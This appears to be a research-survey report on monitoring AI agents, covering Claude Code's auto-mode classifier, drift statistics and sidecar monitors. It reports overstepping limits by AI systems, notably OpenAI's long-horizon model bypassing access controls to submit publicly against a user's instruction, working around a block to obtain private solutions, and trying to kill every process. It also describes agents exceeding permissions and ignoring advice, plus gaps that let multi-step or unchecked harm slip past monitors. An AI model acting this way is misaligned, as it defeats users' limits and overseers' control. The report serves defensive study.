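The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, since nothing of theirs was at risk, but they knew they were being evaluated, though not for what. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them an easier test for the classifier than the ambiguous actions in the March set. The study also gives no rate of false blocks, so the 89% is hard to interpret, since a monitor that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product.

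Even with those reservations, the human result is a reason to doubt that approval prompts are a reliable safeguard. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. Part of this gap may be because most commands are harmless and many plans need changes. The gap would also fit with people giving more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

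Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

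### Harder tests

Error rates can vary greatly with the type of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's verdict on each with a reference answer. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

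Part of the problem was that 37% of the 253 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier does not check. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often edited a system's state file directly, which had the same effect. In the clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 93% of the forbidden actions.

The classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the harmless ones, out of 160 in total. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and do not think their results contradict Anthropic's. They tested the April 2026 version, before several changes. But the false positive rate was about 80 times the one Anthropic had measured on its employees' work, so an operator can't assume that a published rate applies to a different agent.

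A shop could easily have the coverage problem if its monitor checks the refund tool but not the tool that edits order records. If the payment system automatically refunds any order marked "returned", the agent can pay out money by changing one field.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

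Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, ran 72 attacks ten times each, hiding instructions in content the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the monitor itself, because with auto mode off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models averaged only 0.09%. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), another researcher later that month reported attacks that succeeded in most of a handful of runs.

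### The cost of a two-stage check

The average cost of checking one action in two stages is

c1 + p × c2

where c1 is the cost of the fast filter, c2 is the cost of the reasoning stage, and p is the share of actions that the filter passes to it. On Anthropic's own traffic, p was about 8.5%.

If the filter uses 1 unit of compute per action, the reasoning stage uses 20, and the filter sends 8.5% of actions to the reasoning stage, each action takes 1 + 0.085 × 20 = 2.7 units on average. Reasoning about every action would take 20 units per action, more than seven times as much. A more cautious filter that sent 17% of actions to the reasoning stage would raise the average to only 4.4 units.

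The factor of 20 is illustrative. In auto mode, both stages use the same model and almost the same prompt, so the reasoning stage can reuse most of the filter's processing of the transcript. Its extra computation comes mainly from generating its reasoning. An operator could also use a smaller model as the filter. This would lower c1 but might let dangerous actions through more often, and the reasoning stage would never check those actions.

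Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen outputs, use the same arrangement. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers' overhead fell to about 1%. A monitor that judges tool calls could have higher or lower overhead. For auto mode, Anthropic mentions only "a small number of extra tokens per tool call", which it stopped charging subscribers for in August.

### Why most blocks would be wrong

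The refund agent takes 120,000 actions a day, of which 12 are harmful. If the shop's monitor had the error rates that Anthropic measured in March, a day would look like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 harmful actions | 10 | 2 |
| 119,988 harmless actions | 480 | 119,508 |

The monitor would stop ten of the twelve harmful actions, but it would block 490 actions in total, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

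These rates may not apply to a shop, because they come from programmers at one company and from 52 selected incidents, and a refund agent's work is quite different. Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the real rates could be much worse. But the refund agent has a few fixed tools and a written policy, which might make its actions easier to judge.

The low share of correct blocks follows from the base rate, meaning how common harmful actions are in the first place. There are about 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. The monitor wrongly blocks one harmless action in 250, so it produces 40 false blocks for every harmful action that exists. In general, if b is the base rate, r the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f its false positive rate, then

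share of blocks that are correct = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b = 0.0001, r = 0.83 and f = 0.004, this comes to 0.02. Catching all twelve harmful actions would raise it only to 0.024. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000, almost 50 times lower than the published figure.

The fast filter alone would do far worse. Each day it would block about 11 harmful actions and about 10,200 harmless ones, so about one block in 900 would be correct. Adding the reasoning stage removes more than 9,700 of those false blocks a day but lets through about one more harmful action, a trade-off most teams would probably accept.

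Another way to improve the ratio is to check fewer actions. If the monitor examined only the 6,000 refunds a day, and all twelve harmful actions were refunds, it would make 24 false blocks and ten correct ones, so about 29% of its blocks would be right. Claude Code's rules similarly exempt harmless actions such as reading a file, which is unlikely to delete anything. The shop would have to choose its exemptions carefully, because looking up an order can expose another customer's address.

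The staff time spent on a false block depends on whether a person or the agent deals with it. If a member of staff spent two minutes on each of the 490 blocks, the shop would need about 16 hours of work a day. The reviewers would also soon learn that nearly every alert was wrong, and the August study suggests they would then read new alerts less carefully. If staff handled only the blocked refunds and the agent retried everything else, the staff's work would take about an hour a day.

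Counts of blocks are also easy to misread because they include false positives. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless checked actions would contain at least one false refusal. Someone has to examine a sample of the refusals to find out how many were right. Gusto's engineers describe the blocks as well timed, though Anthropic chose which customers to interview.

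### Waiting for the verdict

The cost formula also gives the average delay if its inputs are in seconds instead of money. If the filter takes half a second and the reasoning stage takes five seconds, the average action waits about 0.9 seconds, and a refund session with 12 tool calls takes about 11 seconds longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch of a possible small effect on speed but gave no number.

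An action that goes through both stages waits five and a half seconds, which is longer than the average. If the filter flagged 8.5% of the refund agent's calls, about two-thirds of its sessions would include at least one such pause. Phone callers would hear the pause as silence, though customers typing in a chat window may not notice it.

Many agents don't need to respond immediately. Pan and colleagues found that 17% of the deployed agents in their survey had no set limit on response time. In 15 of their 20 case studies, the agents could run in the background, including one that prepared insurance approvals for clinicians. Some teams processed requests hourly or overnight. The agents in the other five case studies had to respond in real time. They included voice agents, for which delay was the main obstacle to deployment.

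For a coding agent, live monitoring is often best compared with manual approval by someone who is away from their desk. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Some users still return to manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto checks each call himself when a session touches live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends human review for such high-stakes changes.

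Operators can shorten the wait without weakening every check. If nine of the refund agent's twelve calls were lookups that could safely skip the classifier, the classifier would add less than three seconds to the average session. Claude Code can also have Anthropic's servers review actions as part of the agent's own requests to the model, so it doesn't have to send a separate request for each verdict.

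### Harm spread over several steps

A monitor that judges each action alone can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Suppose the shop's monitor blocks any refund above $100, and the agent pays one customer six $50 refunds for the same order. The monitor would allow all six because each is within the limit. Or suppose the agent changes the delivery address on an account and, a few steps later, sends a replacement for a parcel that never went missing. The monitor would allow both actions because customers ask for address changes and replacements every day.

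Auto mode has some protection against harm that builds up gradually, because the classifier receives earlier tool calls as well as the current one. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge what the script does. It can also allow the agent to delete a job that the agent created earlier in the session. But the March tests count errors on individual actions, so they do not measure how often the classifier catches gradual harm.

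The history can also be incomplete. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything until she has reviewed it, the classifier finds that limit by rereading the conversation at each check. Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A fixed "deny" rule would still apply after the conversation is shortened.

Delegation creates another gap. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent sees the instructions as if a user had written them, so everything in the task looks authorised. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier before the handover, while the original conversation is still available. The classifier also reviews the second agent's full action history at the end, but by then the actions have taken effect, and it can only attach a warning to the report.

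The natural remedy is to give the monitor more history, but a monitor that reread the full conversation before every tool call would process nearly as much text as the agent's own model. Reusing earlier processing reduces the compute needed but doesn't eliminate it. More text can also make the verdicts worse, as Anthropic found when it added the agent's messages and the tool results.

Keeping a running summary, like the safety state that *SafetyDrift* updates at each step, takes less computation. The shop could store the total refunded on each order and check it before every payment. This would stop the six $50 refunds at the third one, even if the agent made them in separate sessions, where a monitor that read only the current session would miss the pattern. But a total catches only the patterns it was designed to track, so the changed address followed by a replacement parcel would still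 get through.

Even a monitor with the complete history may detect a harmful pattern late. If the false replacement is the first sign of a problem, the monitor can still stop the parcel, but by then the agent has already changed the address.

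## How drift is measured

Scoring how far an agent has drifted from a reference may reveal problems that a running total of refunds would miss. Drift can happen within one run or build up across many.

### Drift within one run

During a long run, an agent can drift from its task or stop following a limit. For example, a refund agent asked about a late parcel might do several lookups and then cancel an order the customer wanted to keep.

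Agents often exceed their permissions while doing what looks like useful work. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used three LLM judges to examine the first violation in each of 600 runs where agents from three models had exceeded their permissions. The judges classed about 97% of these violations as steps towards completing the task. A monitor that only checks whether the agent is still working on its task would miss most of them. The judges barely agreed on the reasons for the failures, so their labels are a rough guide.

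*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says constraint drift occurs when a safety rule stops governing the agent's actions, even though it may still appear in the prompt. The paper distinguishes five kinds, which can overlap. The examples here apply them to the shop.

| Kind of drift | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary drops or blurs the rule | "Refund only to the original card" becomes "issue the refund" |
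| Authority | A permission widens when one agent delegates to another | A helper that may read orders starts editing them |
| Information flow | Sensitive data enters messages, memory or tool calls | A customer's address ends up in a note to another agent |
| Accountability | The log lacks evidence that the action was allowed | The log shows a refund but no approval |
| Utility-induced | Task success wins out over the rule | The agent skips a fraud check to close the case |

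Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 recorded runs from a privacy benchmark. The final output leaked private data in 27% of runs, but messages between agents or writes to shared memory did so in 69%. Filtering the final output cut its leaks to 3% but left the internal leaks unchanged. The study counts leaks over whole runs, so it does not show that agents follow rules less closely as a run goes on, which is what "drift" suggests.

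### Drift across many runs

An agent can also behave consistently within each session but differently from last month. The vendor may have updated the model, new customers may be asking for different things, or a tool may be returning results in a new format.

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) treats measuring drift as a problem of statistical process control, which factories use to detect changes in a production line. The operator chooses a score for each interaction, estimates how the score normally behaves, and raises an alarm when later scores persistently depart from that pattern. The score could be an error rate, the share of requests the agent refuses, or how often people correct it. The paper is a discussion without experiments, but the statistical methods are decades old.

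A drift monitor detects changes in an agent's behaviour rather than harm. If the refund agent has taken twelve harmful actions a day since its launch, its behaviour has not drifted, so the monitor raises no alert.

### Choosing a reference

Every measure of drift needs a reference. The simplest is a written rule or permission, and others include a set of approved runs or the agent's own early behaviour. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a monitor for coding agents, uses short texts that describe good and bad behaviour, and scores how closely each user prompt resembles them. The choice of texts affected its accuracy more than the choice of model used to compare prompts with them.

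*DriftGuard* (2026) compares pairs of counterfactual runs to measure how an agent's memory affects it. It checks whether the two runs differ in the tools they call, the arguments they pass or the structure of the calls. It assesses the consequences for security and the task separately from these differences, because a different plan may be just as good. This comparison avoids confusing a change in the agent with a change in its customers, but it requires an extra run.

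With most other references, a justified change can look like a fault. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and refunds rise from 5% to 20% of the agent's actions. The agent is doing its job, but its tool use would look the same if it had started refunding everyone who complained. The shop could separate the two cases with a score that depends less on demand, such as the share of refunds without an eligible claim, but the monitor would then need the order records and the refund policy as well as the tool names.

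A model update can make the reference useless. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) built a monitor that learns from healthy runs and then looks for unusual steps. Dubey calibrated it on one small open model, then applied it to an agent that used another model for the same tasks. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and was no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. Dubey had inserted most of the faults in these test runs, but the result is a good reason to collect a new reference after every change of model.

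### Rules on the trajectory

An explicit rule compares a run with a written requirement. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

- The agent must read the order record before it issues a refund.
- The refund must not exceed the price of the returned items.
- The order must belong to the customer in the conversation.

The software checks the stored sequence of calls against the rules after each step and counts any violation as drift. This method does not need a sample of normal behaviour, so a change in the number of refunds cannot affect it. It can also detect a fault from a single action.

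Dubey compared rules of this kind with the statistical monitor on the same test runs. One rule used the tool results to recompute the total the agent reported, and another checked that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the healthy runs.

Dubey had written the rules after inspecting failures in those runs, so the comparison favoured the rules. On 120 later runs, with the rules unchanged, they caught 93% of failures and flagged none of the 64 healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. The tasks also had definite correct totals, so they resemble refunds much more than open-ended complaints.

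If an agent starts offering refunds to customers who only wanted a replacement, each refund may comply with the rules, and only the overall pattern will look odd.

### Comparing tool use with a reference

One way to find such a pattern is to compare the agent's current mix of actions with its usual mix. Suppose the refund agent's actions are normally 70% lookups, 25% replies and 5% refunds, but then shift to 55% lookups, 25% replies and 20% refunds.

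The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns this change into a single number. For each type of action, the monitor multiplies the current share p by the logarithm of p divided by the reference share q, and adds up the results:

KL divergence = sum of p × ln(p / q)

| Action | Reference share, q | Current share, p | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.133 |
| Reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
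| Refund | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.277 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.145 |

The result is about 0.145 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two mixes were identical. The number measures how much evidence an average action from the current traffic gives for the new mix over the old one, so the evidence grows with each action.

A score of 0.145 nats is stronger evidence of drift when it is based on more actions. In a session of 12 actions, a healthy agent would score at least this high by chance about 19% of the time. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a window of the latest 200 tool calls. The monitor sets the threshold at a score that healthy behaviour would rarely exceed, which it estimates by drawing 5,000 simulated windows from the reference mix. The paper uses bits, and 0.145 nats is about 0.21 bits.

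If the shop allowed 0.5% of healthy windows to raise an alarm, the threshold for a 200-action window would be about 0.03 nats. The shift to 20% refunds would be obvious, but with 600 windows a day, the shop would get about three false alarms daily. A rise in refunds from 5% to 7% would mean 2,400 extra refunds a day but score only 0.004 nats, so a 200-action window would usually miss it. A window of 5,000 actions, about an hour of the shop's traffic, would catch it because the threshold would fall to about 0.001 nats.

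The formula divides by zero if the agent uses a tool that never appears in the reference. Marín and Chaudhary avoid this by adding a small artificial count for every type of action. They describe the design but do not test how well it detects drift.

The divergence also measures only the categories being counted. If the agent paid the usual number of refunds but to the wrong customers, its tool mix would still be normal.

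### Adding up small departures

A windowed comparison has to wait for enough actions to fill the window. The cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, updates after every action:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is 1 if action t is a refund and 0 if it is not. The monitor subtracts the allowance k at each action and keeps the sum from falling below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

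Suppose the shop sets k to 0.125, halfway between the normal refund share of 5% and the 20% that would worry it, and sets h to 2. Each refund then adds 0.875 to the sum, and every other action subtracts 0.125. Starting from zero, three refunds in a row bring the sum to 0.875, 1.75 and then 2.625, which exceeds h and raises an alarm.

A lasting rise to 20% takes longer to detect because the refunds are mixed with other actions. The sum grows by an average of 0.20 − 0.125 = 0.075 per action, so the estimated delay is 2 / 0.075, or about 27 actions. The exact average is about 22, because the sum can't fall below zero, which limits how far a run of actions with few refunds can lower it. At the shop's volume, 22 actions take about 16 seconds.

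The value of k determines which changes the monitor can detect. If refunds doubled to 10% of actions, the sum would still tend to fall, because 0.10 is less than 0.125, and alarms would come mainly from chance clusters of refunds. A smaller k would detect this change but need a higher threshold to avoid extra false alarms.

Dubey's monitor uses the same method within a single run. It predicts each step's measurable features, such as the wording of the output and the tool used, and adds up the prediction errors. The monitor only works if the run lasts long enough after the fault begins. On a public collection of agent runs that others had built, it caught about 5% of all failures. It caught about half of those where the run continued for at least nine steps after the fault began, but in 61% of failures the run ended within three. The refund agent's 12-action sessions could well be too short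 too, so the shop would do better to run its refund sum over all sessions together and use rules inside each one.

### False alarms against delay

Raising h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For the shop's refund sum, assuming that each action is independent of the others, the figures are:

| Threshold h | Average delay after refunds rise to 20% | False alarms a day at 5% refunds |
|---|---|---|
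| 1 | 12 actions | about 1,260 |
| 2 | 22 actions | about 220 |
| 3 | 35 actions | about 35 |
| 5 | about 60 actions | about 1 |

With h = 2, the shop would get a false alarm about every 550 actions, which is too often for a sum over all its traffic. With h = 5, it would get about one false alarm a day and still detect the rise in under a minute. Raising the threshold helps this much because the detection delay grows roughly linearly with it, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

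The same relationship appears in other uses of the method. For networks of agents, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) derives a detection delay that grows at most linearly with the threshold. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the cumulative sum to models' written reasoning, also finds that the delay shrinks as the KL divergence between the old and new behaviour grows. Large changes are therefore easier to catch quickly than small ones.

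Detectors can be much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculated that, at a 1% false alarm rate, the shortest possible delay in detecting invented content was about 1.3 tokens. Its trained cumulative sum detector took 11 to 13 tokens, and a simpler detector took 31. These delays include only the cases that the detectors caught.

The shop's real false alarm rate would probably be higher than the rate in the table, because refunds come in clusters. A faulty batch of kettles or a late delivery van can cause dozens in an hour. The shop should therefore set h from its own records of normal traffic, including some busy periods.

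### When the reference moves

Customers, products and policies change, so a reference from a year ago may cause constant false alarms. One remedy is to compare the agent with its own recent behaviour, but slow drift then changes the reference as well, which makes the drift harder to detect.

Suppose the refund share rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, from 5% to 20% over five months. Each day, the monitor compares a window of 5,000 actions with the average of the previous seven days. The difference is always about 0.4 points, which gives a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats before sampling noise, well below the threshold of 0.001. The monitor would probably not flag any day, even though the refund share quadrupled. If the monitor instead compared each day with a fixed reference from before the rise, the divergence would reach the threshold after about ten days.

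Dubey found a similar weakness within single runs. On four of five sets of test runs with abrupt changes of goal, the monitor caught 66 to 86% of the changes. But no monitor that scored how surprising each step was detected slow changes, because each step was easy to predict from the one before. A measure of the run's consistency with itself detected them weakly.

A threshold that adjusts itself can hide drift too. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* continually adjusts the threshold to hold the long-run rate of alarms at a chosen level. If the agent drifts and does not return, such a threshold could rise until alarms become rare again. Marín and Chaudhary note that an attacker could also cause a monitor to loosen its limits. In their design, automatic interventions can only tighten the limits, so a person has to step in when the limits become too strict.

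The shop could keep a fixed reference to catch slow drift and a recent one to catch sudden changes. It would update the fixed reference only after someone had reviewed and approved the new behaviour. After the kettle recall, for example, a manager could confirm that the extra refunds were proper before adding them to the reference.

### Two studies of simulated drift

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows involving several agents and combined 12 measures, such as changes in tool use and disagreement between agents, into a stability index. The first 20 interactions of each workflow served as the reference. Detectable drift began after a median of 73 interactions, and tasks succeeded 51% of the time in drifting systems, compared with 87% in stable ones.

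These results come from simulated workflows, so they depend on the behaviour Rath built into the simulation and do not show when a real agent would drift. The index also covers 50 interactions at a time, so the first window that excludes the reference period ends at interaction 70. The median is therefore close to the earliest point when the index could compare entirely new behaviour with the reference.

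The figure of 73 interactions is easy to mistake for an observation. Rath's method describes only simulation, but the paper's list of limitations refers to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months. Marín and Chaudhary cite the figure as observed data to support their claim that agents can become unsafe within hundreds of operations.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a system for financial institutions that treats agents as a graph, with a link wherever one agent uses another's output. If an agent fails its tests, the system blocks every agent downstream of it. The system also measures drift in each agent's written reasoning, in four steps:

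1. It converts the reasoning from approved runs into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning, and averages them. The highest-risk agents need at least 500 approved runs, and people must review at least 10% of them.
2. It averages the vectors from the latest production runs, 100 of them in the simulation.
3. It measures the angle between the two averages.
4. It flags the agent if the distance exceeds a threshold based on an accepted rate of false alarms.

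A moderate departure from the reference leads to human review, and a large or persistent one takes the agent out of service. A model update invalidates the reference, so the agent is suspended until it has a new one.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested this on 17 synthetic agents, using random vectors in place of reasoning and no language model. The simulation added drift to one failed agent and the six agents downstream of it, and the monitor flagged those seven and none of the other ten. The added drift was more than three times the threshold in every case, so the test does not show how the monitor would handle a subtle change. It also provides no evidence that drift spreads from one agent to another, because the simulation added the drift to the downstream agents directly.

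A common shortcut for calibrating the monitor is to split the 500 approved runs in half and use the distance between the halves as the normal amount of variation. In production, the monitor compares an average of 500 runs with an average of 100, which is noisier because the variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, compared with 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the shortcut. In the simulation, a monitor calibrated with the shortcut flagged about 90% of healthy high-risk agents. Resampling with the same numbers of runs as in production removed the problem. The effect is statistical, so it should also apply to real agents, although real traffic varies in ways that the simulation left out.

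### Measurements from real use

A limited search of research preprints found no study that measured how often or how quickly deployed agents drift. There is little research on drift in general. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and related systems, published up to March 2026. Only 14 were mainly about whether a system stays valid over time, compared with 105 about its behaviour.

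*TraceDance* (2026) searched 252,557 real sessions from two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, for undesirable behaviour. It used the examples to build benchmarks rather than to follow an agent over time. Wu's eight-week record of a personal assistant also comes from real operation, but it lists incidents and does not track a score against a reference.

Measuring drift properly would require dated traces, a record of every change to the model, instructions and tools, and a way to separate changes in the agent from changes in its users. Repeating the same test tasks every day would help tell these apart. Until operators publish such data, a shop has no outside estimate of how often its refund agent is likely to drift, so it has to set its thresholds from its own traffic.

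## Sidecar mode: watching in parallel and stepping in

A drift score can affect a run only if something acts on it before the run ends. A sidecar monitor runs alongside the agent and can respond to the score by advising the agent, pausing it, returning it to an earlier state or calling a person.

Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a monitor of this kind that Meta runs beside its developers' coding agent.

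1. The agent works on its task, and the software records each message, tool call and result.
2. At a fixed interval, the software sends the trajectory so far to a second language model. The agent carries on in the meantime.
3. The second model looks for departures from the user's instructions, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly.
4. After each action, the software checks whether a verdict has arrived. If the verdict reports a problem, the software adds advice to the conversation, and the agent reads it before its next step. The user does not see it.

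In one session, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. The agent then received advice naming the right tool and switched to it.

Meta's classifiers found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 runs. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of runs with a single intervention and 79% of runs with several. These figures have no comparison group, and an agent can sometimes get out of a loop without help.

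Meta also ran two controlled comparisons. In the first, the monitor checked every fifth step but gave advice in only some of the runs. It found problems in 18.6% of checks without advice and 15.1% with it. The second split live traffic in half for 15 days. With the monitor on, failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls, and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. Averaging over all sessions, including those with no intervention, dilutes the effect in this trial, but the advice still appears to help much less than the 91% implies. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that did not recover and found that the most common reason, at 37%, was that the agent had ignored the advice.

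This mode also suits voice agents, which can't pause for long. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails* shows how to build a monitor for a ride-share support line. A small, fast model talks to the caller while a larger one reads the caller's last ten turns. If the caller seems to be in danger, the software adds an instruction to alert the safety team, and the agent receives it on its next turn. The monitor reads only the caller's words, so it would miss a false promise by the agent. It also gives each type of warning only once per call. LiveKit sells tools for voice agents, and its tutorial contains no measurements.

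### How many actions run before a stop

If the monitor needs d seconds to reach a verdict and the agent takes an action every a seconds, then

further actions before a stop ≈ d / a

If the monitor takes 8 seconds to reach a verdict and the agent acts every 2 seconds, the harmful action has already run and the agent takes four more before the monitor can stop it.

Checking at intervals widens the gap. If the monitor starts a check after every fifth action, an average of two and a maximum of four more actions can run before the next check begins. This brings the total gap to about six actions on average and eight at worst.

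At 2 seconds each, the refund agent's 12 tool calls take 24 seconds. If the monitor starts a check after each call, the verdict arrives four calls later. If the third call is harmful, the verdict arrives after the seventh, and the monitor can prevent the last five. If the eighth call or a later one is harmful, the verdict arrives too late to stop anything. The agent usually pays refunds late in a session, after reading the order and the policy, so this monitor would rarely prevent much. A four-action delay matters far less for a coding agent that takes thousands of actions, unless one of those four is destructive.

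Ordinary accuracy scores ignore this delay. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how often an alarm came within a set number of steps after a coding agent went wrong. Across 9,429 runs, detectors that match fixed text patterns and those that interpret meaning differed fourfold on this measure, a gap that did not appear in their accuracy scores. No method combined a high catch rate with few false alarms and timely warnings. *StepSafe* (2026) gives a monitor no credit for prevention if it intervenes after the last action it could have prevented.

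A verdict on the last few steps of a run comes too late if the agent has already finished. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for scientific research agents. Its monitor looks for faults such as invented citations and exaggerated results. When the agent tries to finish, the software keeps the session open until the monitor has read the remaining steps, then sends any violations back for correction.

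In 60 pairs of runs, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end with the monitor on, compared with 14.9 without it. The monitor and the detector that counted the violations used the same language model and checklist, so the agents may have corrected mainly what that model could find. The method also requires the output to be a report, which the agent can revise before anyone receives it. The shop could hold the refund agent's closing message for 8 seconds and stop a false statement about a refund, but the money would already have been paid out.

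### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to it, and it took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had missed.

Previous models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, while the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access and then submitted publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

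In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a control that had blocked it. Each step could pass a check on its own, even though the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It had also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. It then added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if it was a false alarm.

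To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The test is hard to assess because OpenAI published no rates for catches, misses or false alarms. Replays are also inexact. The model's choices vary at random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect, so the misbehaviour may take a different form or not happen at all. The replayed cases came from the incidents that had prompted the safeguards, so they are a poor guide to new kinds of failure.

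The severity ratings are also open to question. In one miss, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on that machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. That action looks more serious when rated by its intended effect.

The company describes the first safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. It does not publish how long the monitor takes to reach a verdict or whether the agent waits for one, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap. The incidents are good evidence that checking single actions is not enough for a model like this, but they provide little information about how well the new monitor works.

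### LivePlan: rules before each step

Better measurements exist for less serious failures. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a system for agents that fix reported bugs. The agents are instructed to find the fault, reproduce it, write a patch and validate it. LivePlan checks for departures from this plan and for wasted effort.

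Its monitor keeps two summaries of the run. One is a graph of the agent's actions and thoughts, in which repetition shows up as a loop. The other is a list of the phases the agent has gone through, which reveals a skipped phase or a long stretch in one phase. Fixed rules check the two summaries for ten kinds of drift.

| Pattern | Kinds of drift | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped phase | Patching before finding the fault; finishing without a patch; submitting before validating | Block |
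| Going in circles | Repeating the same reasoning; repeating a loop of actions | Block |
| Stuck in one phase | Too long spent on searching, reproducing, patching or validating | Advise |
| Repeated action | Going back to something already viewed | Advise |

"Too long" means seven steps in a row in the same phase. In unaided runs, the longest stretch in one phase averaged 5.6 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.6 when it failed, so the threshold only loosely separates successful runs from failed ones.

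When the agent proposes a step, LivePlan provisionally adds it to both summaries and applies the rules. If no rule matches, the step runs. If one does, LivePlan prepares advice by asking a stronger language model, the advisor, to suggest one next step. For a cooldown of five steps after each request to the advisor, it uses a stock message instead.

When a drift is blocking, LivePlan stops the proposed step from running and gives the agent the advice. For any other drift, the step runs and the agent receives the advice afterward. After five blocks in a row, LivePlan lets the next step through so the agent cannot get stuck forever.

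LivePlan therefore mixes two modes. As in live mode, every step waits for the rules, and LivePlan can block it. But LivePlan contacts the agent only when drift appears, and for half of the drift types it only gives advice, as a sidecar does. The rules take only milliseconds, so they add almost no delay. The advisor is slower, averaging 6 to 40 seconds depending on the set-up, and the agent waits for it even when the step will run anyway.

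The researchers tested LivePlan on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software issues. For comparison, they ran a version that consulted the same advisor every five steps, with no rules.

| Agent's model | Solved unaided | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan | Cost per task, unaided and with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 34.1% | $0.05, $0.15 |
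| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 26.1% | 28.4% | $0.78, $1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.5% | 58.0% | $0.24, $0.24 |

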